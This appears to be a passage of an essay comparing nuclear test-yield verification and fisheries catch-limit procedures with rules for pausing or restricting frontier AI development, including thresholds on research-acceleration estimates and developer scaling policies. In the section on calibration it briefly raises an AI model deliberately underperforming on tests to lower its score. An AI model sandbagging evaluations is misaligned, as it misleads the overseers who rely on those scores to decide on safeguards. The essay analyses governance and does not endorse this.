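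The experts recommended a system based on Penney's proposal. Their report, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year in continental areas would look like deep explosions of about five kilotons. Inspectors would visit the sites of suspicious events, but the experts left open whether a member state could veto a visit.

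The agreed figures lasted less than five months. In October 1958 the United States exploded more devices underground in the Hardtack II series. American seismologists concluded from the recordings that they had overestimated Rainier's magnitude, and lowered their estimate from 4.25 to 4.06. This meant that an explosion of a given yield produced weaker waves and so resembled more earthquakes, because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones. James Fisk, who had led the American experts, told officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

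On 5 January 1959 the American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the Geneva network would reliably identify explosions of about 20 kilotons, but not of five. The next day a panel of American scientists met to look for ways to improve the network without adding staffed posts, as the Office of the Historian's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* records. The panel later recommended 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten.

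The Soviet side refused to consider the new data because the instruments differed from those specified in Geneva. This objection was weak, since the American instruments had performed better in a study of chemical explosions. Soviet scientists later made the stronger objection that the Americans had included stations between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from an explosion in their average. These stations lie in a "shadow zone", where the structure of the Earth's upper mantle weakens the waves. Including them lowered the magnitudes and so raised the number of earthquakes that might be mistaken for explosions.

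The revised figures were also unreliable. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s it was apparent that the number in those two countries was close to zero, so on this point the earlier estimate, based on a single test, had been more accurate than the revised one.

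### A limit that only one side could measure well

In 1963 the talks led to a treaty that banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. On 3 July 1974 the superpowers signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, more than ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

A country can measure the yield of its own tests fairly well. Radiochemical analysis, which examines the nuclear by-products of an explosion, is accurate to about 10 percent, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress. But the method requires access to the test site and may reveal how the weapon works, so the United States did not routinely use it on Soviet tests.

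Under the treaty's protocol, each country would supply geological data and two calibration explosions for every geophysically distinct testing area. However, this exchange would begin only after ratification, and the US Senate held back ratification partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields accurately enough, a doubt the data might have eased. Many experts also questioned the value of the data because the protocol contained no independent check on the yields each country would declare. In the meantime, both governments said they would observe the limit.

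### From magnitude to yield

The relation between the yield Y of a test, in kilotons, and the magnitude m of its seismic waves is roughly

m = a + b log<sub>10</sub>(Y).

Magnitude is itself a logarithm of the size of the wave, corrected for distance and for local effects at the instrument. The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and b describes how quickly magnitude grows with yield. Seismologists estimate both from tests of known yield. They can then turn the relation round to estimate an unknown one:

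Y = 10<sup>(m − a)/b</sup>.

The known yields came from American and some French tests, and the standard relation between seismic magnitude and yield described the American site in Nevada. That area is geologically active, and the hot, perhaps partly molten rock deep beneath it absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves. The main Soviet site, Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold, solid rock that transmits the waves strongly. An explosion there produces a higher magnitude than an equal one in Nevada, so applying the Nevada relation to it overestimates its yield.

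Richards and Zavales cite later relations for both sites. For explosions in wet volcanic rock in Nevada, a is 3.92 and b is 0.81. For Balapan, a testing area at Semipalatinsk, a is 4.45 and b is 0.75.

| | Nevada relation | Balapan relation |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of a 150-kiloton explosion | 5.68 | 6.08 |
| Yield implied by magnitude 6.08 | about 465 kilotons | about 150 kilotons |
| Yield implied by magnitude 4.75 | about 11 kilotons | 2.5 kilotons |

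An analyst who ignored the geology would have thought that a Soviet test exactly at the limit was three times the limit.

Analysts treated the difference between the sites as a single number, the bias, and subtracted it from Soviet magnitudes. If b is the same at both sites, ignoring a bias of B multiplies the estimated yield by 10<sup>B/b</sup>. With a bias of 0.35 and a b of 0.75, the factor is 10<sup>0.467</sup>, or about 2.9.

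The US government did make such a correction, so the dispute was about its size. Seismologists could estimate the bias by comparing P waves, which travel through the deep interior, with waves that stay near the surface and largely avoid the hot rock. This gave a magnitude difference of 0.3 to 0.4 between the sites. Over a decade, scientific panels repeatedly advised the government to use a larger correction, and it raised the figure several times. An error of only 0.1 changes every estimated yield by 36 percent, which turns a 150-kiloton test into one of 204 kilotons. Adding distant stations doesn't remove the error, because the rock beneath the explosion affects the readings at all of them.

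The last row of the table concerns a limit the two sides nearly adopted. In 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which its experts thought corresponded to about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted that threshold, but the talks failed on other points. A magnitude limit would have avoided arguments over converting magnitude to yield, but it would have allowed explosions about four times as large in Nevada as at Balapan.

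An explosion in March 1960 gave an early hint that the same yield might produce seismic waves of different strengths at different sites. Soviet engineers detonated 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, and the Soviet Union reported that the waves were as strong as those from five kilotons under Rainier's conditions. Albert Latter, an American physicist, did not accept this because the report came without "confirmatory details". Richards and Zavales now consider the comparison realistic.

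### The charge of Soviet violations

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests constituted a "likely violation" of the treaty. Soviet tests had aroused suspicion because several had much higher magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons, and because the largest explosions in Kazakhstan had grown markedly about two years after the treaty was signed.

Geology could explain the first observation. Outside scientists could examine the question because the United States had declassified enough yields for them to work out the Nevada relation (Evernden and Marsh 1987). Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, and his colleagues estimated the yields of the six largest Kazakh tests between 1976 and 1986 using a correction of 0.35. From P waves alone they obtained 140 to 176 kilotons, with a mean of 153. Adding surface waves, where available, lowered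 the mean to 150. With a correction of only 0.25 and b at 0.75, the P-wave estimates would have been 190 to 239 kilotons, and all six tests would have looked like violations.

Even with the right correction, an estimate above 150 kilotons doesn't prove a violation. If a country tests repeatedly at exactly 150 kilotons, about half the estimates will be higher. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 might have central estimates above the limit, depending on the method. The same method put roughly as many American tests above the limit. Statistical studies at Lawrence Livermore, which designed American nuclear weapons and had little reason to be lenient, found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit.

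The growth in the yields of Soviet tests was evidence of cheating only if the earlier tests had already been at the limit. A similar pattern had appeared in Kazakhstan in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviet Union may also have moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic.

Officials described the uncertainty in a way that exaggerated the opportunity to cheat. The Defense Department told the Senate that seismic estimates were uncertain by a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons could have been as large as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment answered that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and three such tests had about one chance in 64,000 of all measuring that low.

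The second figure is too optimistic because it assumes that the errors in the three measurements are independent. The same study attributed most of the uncertainty to the uncalibrated test site, and an error in the site correction would affect all three measurements in the same way. Calibration was therefore more valuable than the calculation implied.

### Cables at the test site

The administration wanted to measure each large Soviet explosion at the test site with a system called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the expanding shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable, and equipment on the surface records how quickly the intact length shrinks. A larger explosion drives the shock wave faster, so the engineers can calculate the yield from this speed and the properties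 of the rock. They have to survey the holes carefully, because an error of one metre in the distance from the explosion changes an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50 kilotons.

The table compares the two methods using the study's figures. An uncertainty factor of 1.3 means that in 95 cases out of 100, the true yield will lie between the estimate divided by 1.3 and the estimate multiplied by 1.3.

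| | Distant seismic instruments | CORRTEX |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty factor near 150 kilotons | 2 as officially stated; 1.5 to 1.6 with several types of wave; 1.3 after calibration | 1.3 |
| Access to the test site | Only for calibration | Foreign staff and equipment at every test |
| Use against secret tests | Can detect them | None |

Combining types of seismic wave made yield estimates more precise because the random errors of each type were largely independent. At Nevada, estimates from the best single type had an uncertainty factor of 1.45, while estimates from three types together had a factor of 1.33. But combining types could not remove the bias between sites.

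The parties could calibrate a site using independent yield measurements from CORRTEX cables. After that, distant instruments would be about as accurate as the cables, and the parties would no longer need CORRTEX. The administration nevertheless wanted to use it at every test above 50 kilotons.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

In July 1987 Soviet negotiators invited American scientists to measure an explosion at Semipalatinsk with both CORRTEX and seismic instruments, and asked to do the same in Nevada. By November the two sides had agreed on joint tests in which each would demonstrate its preferred method at the other's site (Los Angeles Times, *U.S., Soviets to Hold Joint Nuclear Tests*). They committed to the Joint Verification Experiment at the Washington summit in December (White House statement, Reagan Library, 1988). The formal agreement followed in May 1988 (James Martin Center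 for Nonproliferation Studies, *Joint Verification Experiment*).

The first explosion, called Kearsarge, was in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Soviet scientists measured its yield from the shock wave in the rock. American scientists did the same at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Teams from both countries were at both sites with their own equipment. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that the Nevada test cost $25 million and served only to demonstrate the monitoring methods. At Semipalatinsk the Soviet hosts let the Americans bring their own drilling rig and bore a hole to their own specifications.

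An independently measured yield at each site let seismologists confirm the bias. Priestley, Walter and colleagues also recorded the September test at four stations within 750 kilometres (*Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, 1990). Using the Nevada relation for Lg waves, which travel through the crust and largely avoid the hot rock beneath Nevada, they estimated its yield at 118 kilotons. The Nevada relation for P waves would have given about 370 kilotons for an explosion of that size at Balapan.

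On the day of the second explosion, the White House said that the experiments had demonstrated the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988). This was more a negotiating position than a finding, since the administration wanted the Soviet Union to accept the system for routine use. The method was intrusive because it brought foreign engineers and drilling equipment to a nuclear test site.

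Scientists could not determine the exact size of the bias from one explosion. If they knew its yield to within a factor of 1.3, they could estimate the bias only to within about 0.09 magnitude units, even with perfect seismic readings. That was precise enough to distinguish a bias of 0.35 from zero, but not from 0.30.

In 1989, Soviet scientists published yields for a number of past explosions at Semipalatinsk, which provided more calibration points. Ringdal (1989) compared them with recordings from NORSAR, a group of seismic stations in Norway. In principle, the Soviet Union could have understated all the published yields by the same proportion without changing their relative sizes. The jointly measured explosion made that harder because it gave outsiders an independent yield measurement at the same test site.

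The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* says that the comparison of methods made possible the 1990 verification protocol and ratification by both countries. The treaty took effect in 1990, 16 years after it was signed.

### Why agreement became possible

Shared calibration tests seem to have helped because each side took part in the measurement. The 1974 protocol had provided for calibration explosions, but experts distrusted a scheme that relied on each country to declare its own yields. In the joint experiment, each country brought its own equipment to the other's site, and the two countries agreed on verification within two years.

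Scientists had begun exchanging site data before the governments agreed. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up monitoring stations near both countries' main test sites. Scientists from both countries would staff them and make the data openly available. Such data could improve estimates of the bias, but calibrating the yield scale required a test of known yield.

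Stating the uncertainty in yield estimates helped seismologists explain why some lawful tests would appear to exceed 150 kilotons. Its effect on politicians is less clear, because advocates could make the same two methods look very different or nearly alike by choosing the confidence levels. For a test measured at 150 kilotons, a method with an uncertainty factor of 1.3 gives a range of 115 to 195 kilotons at 95 percent confidence. A method with a factor of two gives almost the same range, 118 to 191 kilotons, at 50 percent confidence.

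A change in political interest probably mattered most. Before the joint experiment, scientists had known about the bias for years, and the Livermore studies had found the Soviet record consistent with compliance. The Soviet Union stopped testing from August 1985 to February 1987. In August 1986 the US House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to cut off money for tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint and accepted monitoring. Congress dropped the measure after the administration promised to submit the 1974 treaty and a companion treaty on peaceful explosions to the Senate. The Soviet offer of joint measurements and formal negotiations followed in 1987.

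One case can't show how much each of these conditions contributed. But calibration required the Soviet government to admit American scientists to its main test site, and better seismology could not have forced it to do so.

### What AI developers can't calibrate

AI developers could copy part of this procedure. Several testers could run the same reference models, measure how their harnesses change the scores, and correct for the difference. This would make their results agree, but it wouldn't show that any of them was right. An explosion's debris, shock wave and distant tremors are all evidence of a single physical quantity, the energy released, and a model has no comparable quantity. No reference experiment could have determined which scale of task difficulty METR should use for Anthropic's models, because the choice of scale is part of what "capability" means there.

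Geology also changes very slowly, so once seismologists had calibrated the Soviet site, they could apply the result to both earlier and later tests there. Harness effects are much less stable, even for one model. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores varied so much with reasoning effort that a correction derived from one setting would have been badly wrong for another.

Governments also worried that a country might hide a test in a large underground cavity, which weakens the seismic waves. Latter's theory suggested that a cavity could weaken them by a factor of up to 300. Experiments found a factor of about 70 for low-frequency waves and less than 10 for high-frequency ones. The Office of Technology Assessment's formula for salt implies that fully muffling a 150-kiloton explosion would take a cavity about 130 metres in radius. Nobody has established a similar limit on how far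 a model could lower its own score by deliberately underperforming.

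## Agreeing on the decision rule before the data arrive

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests, then argued about how to estimate a test's size from seismic data, when each government already knew which interpretation it preferred. Fisheries scientists have instead tried writing the rule for turning future measurements into a catch limit, called a management procedure, before anyone knows what those measurements will be. Two international commissions, one for whaling and one for tuna, adopted management procedures after years of deadlock. The tuna commission has used one since 2012, but the whaling commission has never set a commercial quota with its procedure.

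### How a management procedure works

The work has six steps:

1. The parties name the data they will use and how they will collect them.
2. They write several candidate formulas, each of which turns the data into a catch limit.
3. They build a computer model of the stock for every serious theory about it, including theories that some of them reject.
4. They run each formula in each simulated world for decades, using data with the kinds of errors that real surveys contain.
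5. They choose a formula that performs acceptably in all the worlds, and tune it to get the balance they want between catch and risk.
6. They collect the real data and follow the formula.

The parties can agree on a decision rule without agreeing on which theory is true. Suppose two countries share a fish stock of 1,000 tonnes. One believes it grows by 10 percent a year before fishing, and the other believes 2 percent. They compare two rules over ten years. The first fixes the catch at 60 tonnes a year. The second starts at 60 tonnes, then raises the catch by 10 percent whenever the yearly survey shows growth and cuts it by 20 percent whenever the survey shows a decline.

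| | Stock grows 10% a year | Stock grows 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed catch | Stock 1,640 t; total catch 600 t | Stock 560 t; total catch 600 t |
| Adjusted catch | Stock 1,220 t; total catch 920 t | Stock 890 t; total catch 290 t |

If the pessimist is right, the fixed catch removes almost half the stock, while the adjusted catch removes about a tenth. If the optimist is right, the adjusted catch gives the fleets 50% more fish than the fixed catch would. Both countries therefore have a reason to accept the adjusted catch, even if they still disagree about biology.

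### The whaling procedure

The International Whaling Commission adopted its first formula for setting catch limits in 1975, according to a history of whaling regulation by its then secretary, Ray Gambell. The formula depended on quantities that scientists could not estimate well, such as the largest catch a stock could sustain indefinitely. In 1982 the Commission voted to set all commercial limits to zero. One reason for the pause, according to Hammond and Donovan, was that nobody could calculate safe limits with the methods then available.

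The International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* explains that, for the replacement, the scientists began with the data they had and were likely to get. Five teams submitted competing procedures and tested them on the same simulated whale populations. In some simulations, the reported catches were half the true ones, the surveys overcounted the whales, or an epidemic killed half of them. In 1991, the Scientific Committee chose Justin Cooke's procedure.

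Cooke's formula, the Catch Limit Algorithm, has only two inputs: the history of catches, and estimates of the number of whales with their statistical uncertainty. The catch limit is zero when a stock is below 54 percent of its original size. Above that level it is

limit = 3 × r × (D − 0.54) × N,

where N is the present number of whales, D is that number as a share of the original population, and r is a measure of how fast the population can grow. For 10,000 whales at 74 percent of their original number, with an r of 0.02, the limit would be 120 whales a year.

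Nobody knows D or r exactly, so the algorithm calculates the limit for every plausible pair of values, weights each result by how well the pair fits the data, and takes a value somewhat below the middle. When surveys are poor, many plausible values of D are below 0.54, which lowers the limit, often to zero. Countries that want to catch whales therefore have a reason to pay for good surveys.

How cautious to make the rule was a political choice. The scientists offered versions that, in a standard test, left a stock at 60, 66 or 72 percent of its original size after a century of simulated whaling. The Commission chose the 72 percent version, the most cautious.

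The Scientific Committee unanimously recommended the finished procedure in 1993, but the Commission did not adopt it that year, and the Committee's chair, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The United States had its own panel examine the algorithm. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Whaling* (1994) reports that the panel found the algorithm robust and conservative in the tests so far, and thought it safe to use for a short period followed by a thorough review. But the panel wanted more simulations, and the Service advised against calculating any quota until scientists had run them.

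In May 1994 the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) accepted the procedure as complete but barred its use until members had agreed on a wider scheme of inspection and observation. The Commission had just learned that the Soviet Union had substantially under-reported its catches, including blue, humpback and right whales. Historical catches are one of the algorithm's two inputs, so the resolution asked the scientists to investigate the old figures and test how the errors would affect the catch limits.

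Members of the International Whaling Commission never finished the wider scheme. They made some progress, and a 1998 resolution treated the calculated limit as a cap on all removals of whales by people, including accidental catches and ship collisions. But in 2006 the Commission acknowledged that its talks had reached an impasse, and its commercial catch limits are still zero.

Many members opposed commercial whaling no matter how healthy the stocks were, so the procedure, which calculated how many whales a fleet could safely catch, could not settle their dispute with the whaling countries. They also had little reason to complete the scheme, because the catch limit stayed at zero until they did. Norway had formally objected to the moratorium and used the procedure to set its own quotas. It later lowered the tuning level from 72 to 60 percent, which allows larger catches. A party that applies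 an agreed formula by itself can therefore change the result without changing the data.

### Southern bluefin tuna

Southern bluefin tuna is a large, valuable fish, and Australia, Japan and New Zealand used to take most of the catch. In 1994 the three countries set up the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) to agree on a yearly catch. The commission struggled to do so for almost a decade because its members could not agree on the state of the stock, according to *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna* (Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues, 2010).

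Scientists tracked the stock by how many tuna Japanese boats caught for a given amount of fishing. As the fleet concentrated on fewer areas, part of the argument was about how many tuna to assume were in the areas it had left. The stock was recovering if those areas still held as many tuna as the fished ones, but not if they were empty. Japan favoured the optimistic assumption and wanted a higher quota.

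Japan proposed to settle the question by fishing experimentally in those areas, on top of its quota. Australia and New Zealand saw this as a way to catch more fish, and Japan went ahead without their consent in 1998 and 1999. In August 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered the parties to stop experimental fishing unless they all agreed to it or counted the catch against their quotas. A year later an arbitration panel decided it had no jurisdiction and lifted the order, so the rulings left the scientific question open.

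Tsuji (2005), in *Development toward the New Management Scheme for Southern Bluefin Tuna*, attributes the later improvement in relations to independent scientists joining the process as an advisory panel and to members agreeing to develop a management procedure. That work began in 2002. Scientists from all sides built a set of models that covered the plausible states of the stock, so they could take part without giving up their own theories.

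The scientists had a procedure ready by 2005, but in 2006 a review of Japanese fish markets suggested that boats had for many years landed far more southern bluefin than Japan had reported. Japan disputed the scale but accepted a cut in its annual quota from 6,065 to 3,000 tonnes. The scientists had to rebuild the procedure because both the catch history and the catch rates in its models came partly from these false reports.

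In 2009 the members agreed to finish a management procedure in time for 2012. CCSBT's *Adoption of a Management Procedure* records that if they failed, the catch limit would fall to between 5,000 and 6,000 tonnes unless they decided otherwise on the basis of a new stock assessment. The limit at the time was about 9,400 tonnes, so every fishing country stood to lose a third or more of its quota. They adopted the Bali Procedure in 2011.

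CCSBT scientists make a full assessment of the stock every three years, but they calculate the recommended catch only from the formula and its specified data. Scientists can therefore disagree about a new assessment without reopening the quota. A separate process covers exceptional circumstances, when conditions fall outside those simulated.

The Bali Procedure lost one of its inputs when an aerial survey of young tuna ended in 2017. The members replaced it in 2019 with the Cape Town Procedure, which uses catch rates and two genetic methods. One method tags young fish by their DNA and counts how many turn up again in the catch. The other estimates the number of adults from how often sampled fish are close relatives. The simulations for the new procedure also include plausible amounts of unreported fishing, according to CCSBT.

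CCSBT's *Bali Procedure (2011-2020)* reports that the stock's spawning biomass grew from about 5 percent of its original level in 2010 to about 20 percent in 2020, a level the members had aimed to reach by 2035. *CCSBT convention area* (2026) reports a catch of 20,647 tonnes in 2024, roughly double the first limit under the Bali Procedure, with fishing pressure at 0.46 of the level that would give the largest sustainable catch. It still classes the stock as overfished, and the members now aim for 30 percent by 2035.

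The procedure alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the member countries had already cut catches and tightened reporting, and good breeding years may also have helped. But they stopped fighting over the yearly limit after they adopted the procedure, whose main purpose was to end those disputes.

### Coordinated pausing and if-then commitments

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a similar rule for AI in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain research and notify the other developers, who would pause related work. They would study the capability, add safeguards and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. The pause could rely on public pressure, an agreement between developers, a single auditor who tests everyone's models, or law.

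The scheme reduces the commercial penalty for honest testing, because when one developer reports a dangerous result, its rivals must stop too. But this also means that one developer's false alarm stops everyone. If five developers each run a test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and their errors are independent, there is a 23 percent chance in every round that a false alarm stops the whole group. A developer that had fallen behind might not object, because the stop would also keep its rivals from extending their lead.

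Company safety frameworks contain simpler rules. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes a passage that gives the general form: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

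If-then rules specify the response in advance, but usually not how to interpret the evidence. For example, Anthropic's threshold for research acceleration includes a number and a duty that follows from reaching it, but Anthropic and METR could still interpret the same evidence differently. Amodei makes a broader and looser promise when he writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. No test result could show that the company had reached that belief.

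### A rule with three outcomes

A fuller rule could use METR's estimate of research acceleration and its 95 percent interval. Suppose several developers agree to act on the upper end of the interval:

- below 2, the developer may continue;
- from 2 up to 3.5, it must add safeguards;
- at 3.5 or above, it must stop training more capable models.

Because the rule depends on the upper end of the interval, a less precise measurement can only make the outcome stricter. A rule that stopped a developer only when the whole interval was above 2 would reward imprecise testing. Under that rule, a developer with an estimate of 2.6 accurate to within a factor of 1.2 would have to stop, because the lower end is about 2.2. If the estimate were accurate only to within a factor of 1.5, the lower end would be about 1.7 and the developer could continue.

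In METR's main analysis for October 2026, the upper end of the interval was 1.47 times the estimate. If its other results had equally wide intervals, the rule would give these outcomes:

| Data and method named in the rule | Estimate | Upper end | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative method with the lowest result | 1.1 | 1.6 | Continue |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 2.1 | Add safeguards |
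| METR's main analysis | 1.9 | 2.8 | Add safeguards |
| Alternative method with the highest result | 2.9 | 4.3 | Stop |

Much the same evidence can support all three outcomes. If the parties choose the method after seeing this table, each will argue for the row that suits it. If they choose before the measurement, they have to argue about whose models count, how to scale the difficulty of tasks and which months form the reference period. A company may have a fair idea of which choices would help it, but it can't be certain, and the same choices will apply to its rivals and its own later models.

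Before they sign, the developers can also estimate how often the rule would be wrong. The next table assumes that measured values scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.16 in the logarithm, the figure calculated earlier from METR's interval.

| True acceleration | Continue | Add safeguards | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| 1.3 | 61% | 39% | under 1% |
| 2.0 | 1% | 85% | 14% |
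| 3.0 | 0% | 7% | 93% |

A developer may object that it would have to add safeguards 39 percent of the time when its research was only 1.3 times as fast as before. Raising the first cut-off from 2 to 2.4 would reduce that to about 8 percent, but the rule would then miss a true doubling 10 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. Choosing between these cut-offs is like choosing between 60 and 72 percent of the original whale population. The choice depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and the parties can make it without accusing anyone of misreading a result.

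The simulations should also cover rival explanations of the trend. For example, one group might think that capability jumped once, while another thinks that progress is steadily speeding up. If the rule uses average growth over the past year, a single jump could keep the extra safeguards in place for up to a year after growth has returned to normal. Measuring growth over three months would shorten that to up to three months, but errors in the models' scores would distort the estimate four times as much.

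Developers would find these simulations much harder to build than fisheries scientists did. Tuna models are based on what biologists know about growth, breeding and death, but models of AI progress have no comparable foundation. A test may also saturate within months, leaving little time to see whether the rule works. Even a procedure that works under every theory tested can fail if none of those theories is right. The parties would therefore need something like the tuna commission's process for exceptional circumstances, with a definition narrow enough that a developer cannot call a result exceptional just because it dislikes it.

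The rule would also give developers more reason to manipulate its inputs. METR's estimate rose once it included Anthropic's newest unreleased models, so a developer close to a cut-off could gain by withholding a model's scores or testing it late. The Soviet whaling figures and the Japanese tuna records were also inputs worth manipulating.

### Margins, expiry dates and defaults

A safety margin makes a duty begin below the level the parties fear. It should cover measurement error and the progress a developer could make before the next test. Suppose the parties want no model to pass a score of 180 on a capability index without new safeguards. If scores rise by 29 points a year, the recent trend in METR's graph of Anthropic's models, a developer that tests every three months could gain about 7 points between tests. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, a further 3.3 points would be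 enough to cover any underestimate in 95 percent of tests. The duty should therefore begin at about 169.5.

That margin equals more than four months of progress, which a developer would find burdensome. Monthly tests would reduce it to about 5.7 points, or a little over two months. The developer could then choose between testing more often and accepting the safeguards earlier. For a similar purpose, Anthropic's first scaling policy, of September 2023, called for tests at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms).

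Permissions can also expire. Under the whaling procedure, if eight years pass without a new survey, the catch limit falls by a fifth each year until it reaches zero. A developer's test result goes out of date much faster, because harnesses keep improving. An agreement could make each result expire after six months and require the developer to repeat the test with the best harness then available. If the developer didn't, the stricter rules would apply automatically, without anyone having to prove that the model had become more dangerous.

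The parties need a default for periods when they have no valid result or can't agree on one. The whaling and tuna cases suggest that the default also affects whether the parties finish the procedure. The tuna countries faced a large cut in their catch if they failed, and they finished. In the whaling commission, the default was a catch limit of zero, which was what the opponents of whaling wanted.

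In an AI agreement, a default of "continue" would give the leading developer little reason to settle the details of a test, while a default of "stop" would give its critics and weaker rivals a reason to drag out the talks. A default that burdens every party would give them all more reason to agree. For example, the agreement could require every signatory to delay its next training run by a month for each month the test remains unfinished, until the parties agree or an outside body chooses the test.

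### Duties that depend on rivals

A developer that stops while others continue may lose customers, staff and influence over how the technology develops. Some companies have therefore made their duties conditional on what rivals do.

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's older policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't put the required protections in place before reaching the next capability level. A footnote in that policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in April 2025.

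Anthropic went further in February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, keeps the appendix.

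PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's argument that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. This argument is plausible when a less careful rival is close behind, but weaker when the developer's own model is the danger, because a second dangerous model adds to the risk regardless of what the first one did.

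The clause also makes a shared metric necessary again, because someone has to measure the lead. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the full Epoch Capabilities Index but trailed it on the software version. If both companies' policies had such a clause, each could cite the version on which its model trailed and say that it had no significant lead. Neither would then have to pause when the race was closest, which is when a pause would be most useful. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the Tech Trenches blog, said that Anthropic would never have to keep an earlier pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, because at least one rival never would.

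When Indonesia caught too much, by contrast, the tuna commission's members agreed on a plan for it to repay 91.3 tonnes a year until 2026, and the other countries still had to keep to their own quotas. AI developers could copy this by requiring a company that breaks a limit to delay its next model for longer. If they consider a release clause unavoidable, they could make it depend on an outside assessor confirming a rival's breach, rather than on a developer's own belief that it has fallen behind. The clause could then lift the duty only for the capability concerned, and for a fixed time.

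### A waiting period instead of a capability threshold

Some rules need much less measurement. In a trial, Anthropic keeps each new frontier model out of capability research for 14 days. This rule relies mainly on a date, so nobody has to decide how dangerous the model is or how much it speeds up research. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Anthropic may lengthen the period later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

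Someone must still judge capability, because the trial covers only models that advance the frontier. Applying the rule to every new model would remove that judgement but delay many trivial models. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes an intermediate version. The developer would calculate a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and file it with an auditor. For a set number of days after that, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, the developer could use that version of the model only for safety testing. Any change to the weights changes the hash, so the developer couldn't register one model and deploy another.

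Her rule would cover a family of models once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A minimum capability level would keep harmless models out. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early for a specific purpose, such as countering a model that was already causing damage. Training could continue during the wait, because blocking it would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

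The resulting delay would be modest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated the rule and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants for all developers would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both analyses used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so neither independently confirms the other.

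The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is nearly as good. At 29 index points a year, 14 days of progress amounts to about one point and 60 days to about five. Lifland still considers the wait more useful than Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run. In his team's simulation, delaying pretraining by six weeks postponed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continued. He thinks the real delay would be somewhat longer.

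A waiting period also leaves the company to decide which research counts as safety work and which as capability work. Research on how to train models more reliably may improve both safety and capability, and Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides how to classify it. A stricter rule would keep the new model out of all research except tests of the model itself. That would be simpler to apply, but it would also deny safety researchers their strongest tool during the wait.

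## What happens when much depends on a contested measure

Fixing a decision rule in advance stops the parties from choosing an interpretation to suit the result, but it also means they know which number to work on. The British economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975. Central banks had found fairly stable statistical relationships between the money supply and other economic quantities, but these tended to break down once the banks used them to steer the economy. Goodhart's law now covers any measure that people can gain by changing, and Jared Kaplan cited it in arguing against a limit on perplexity.

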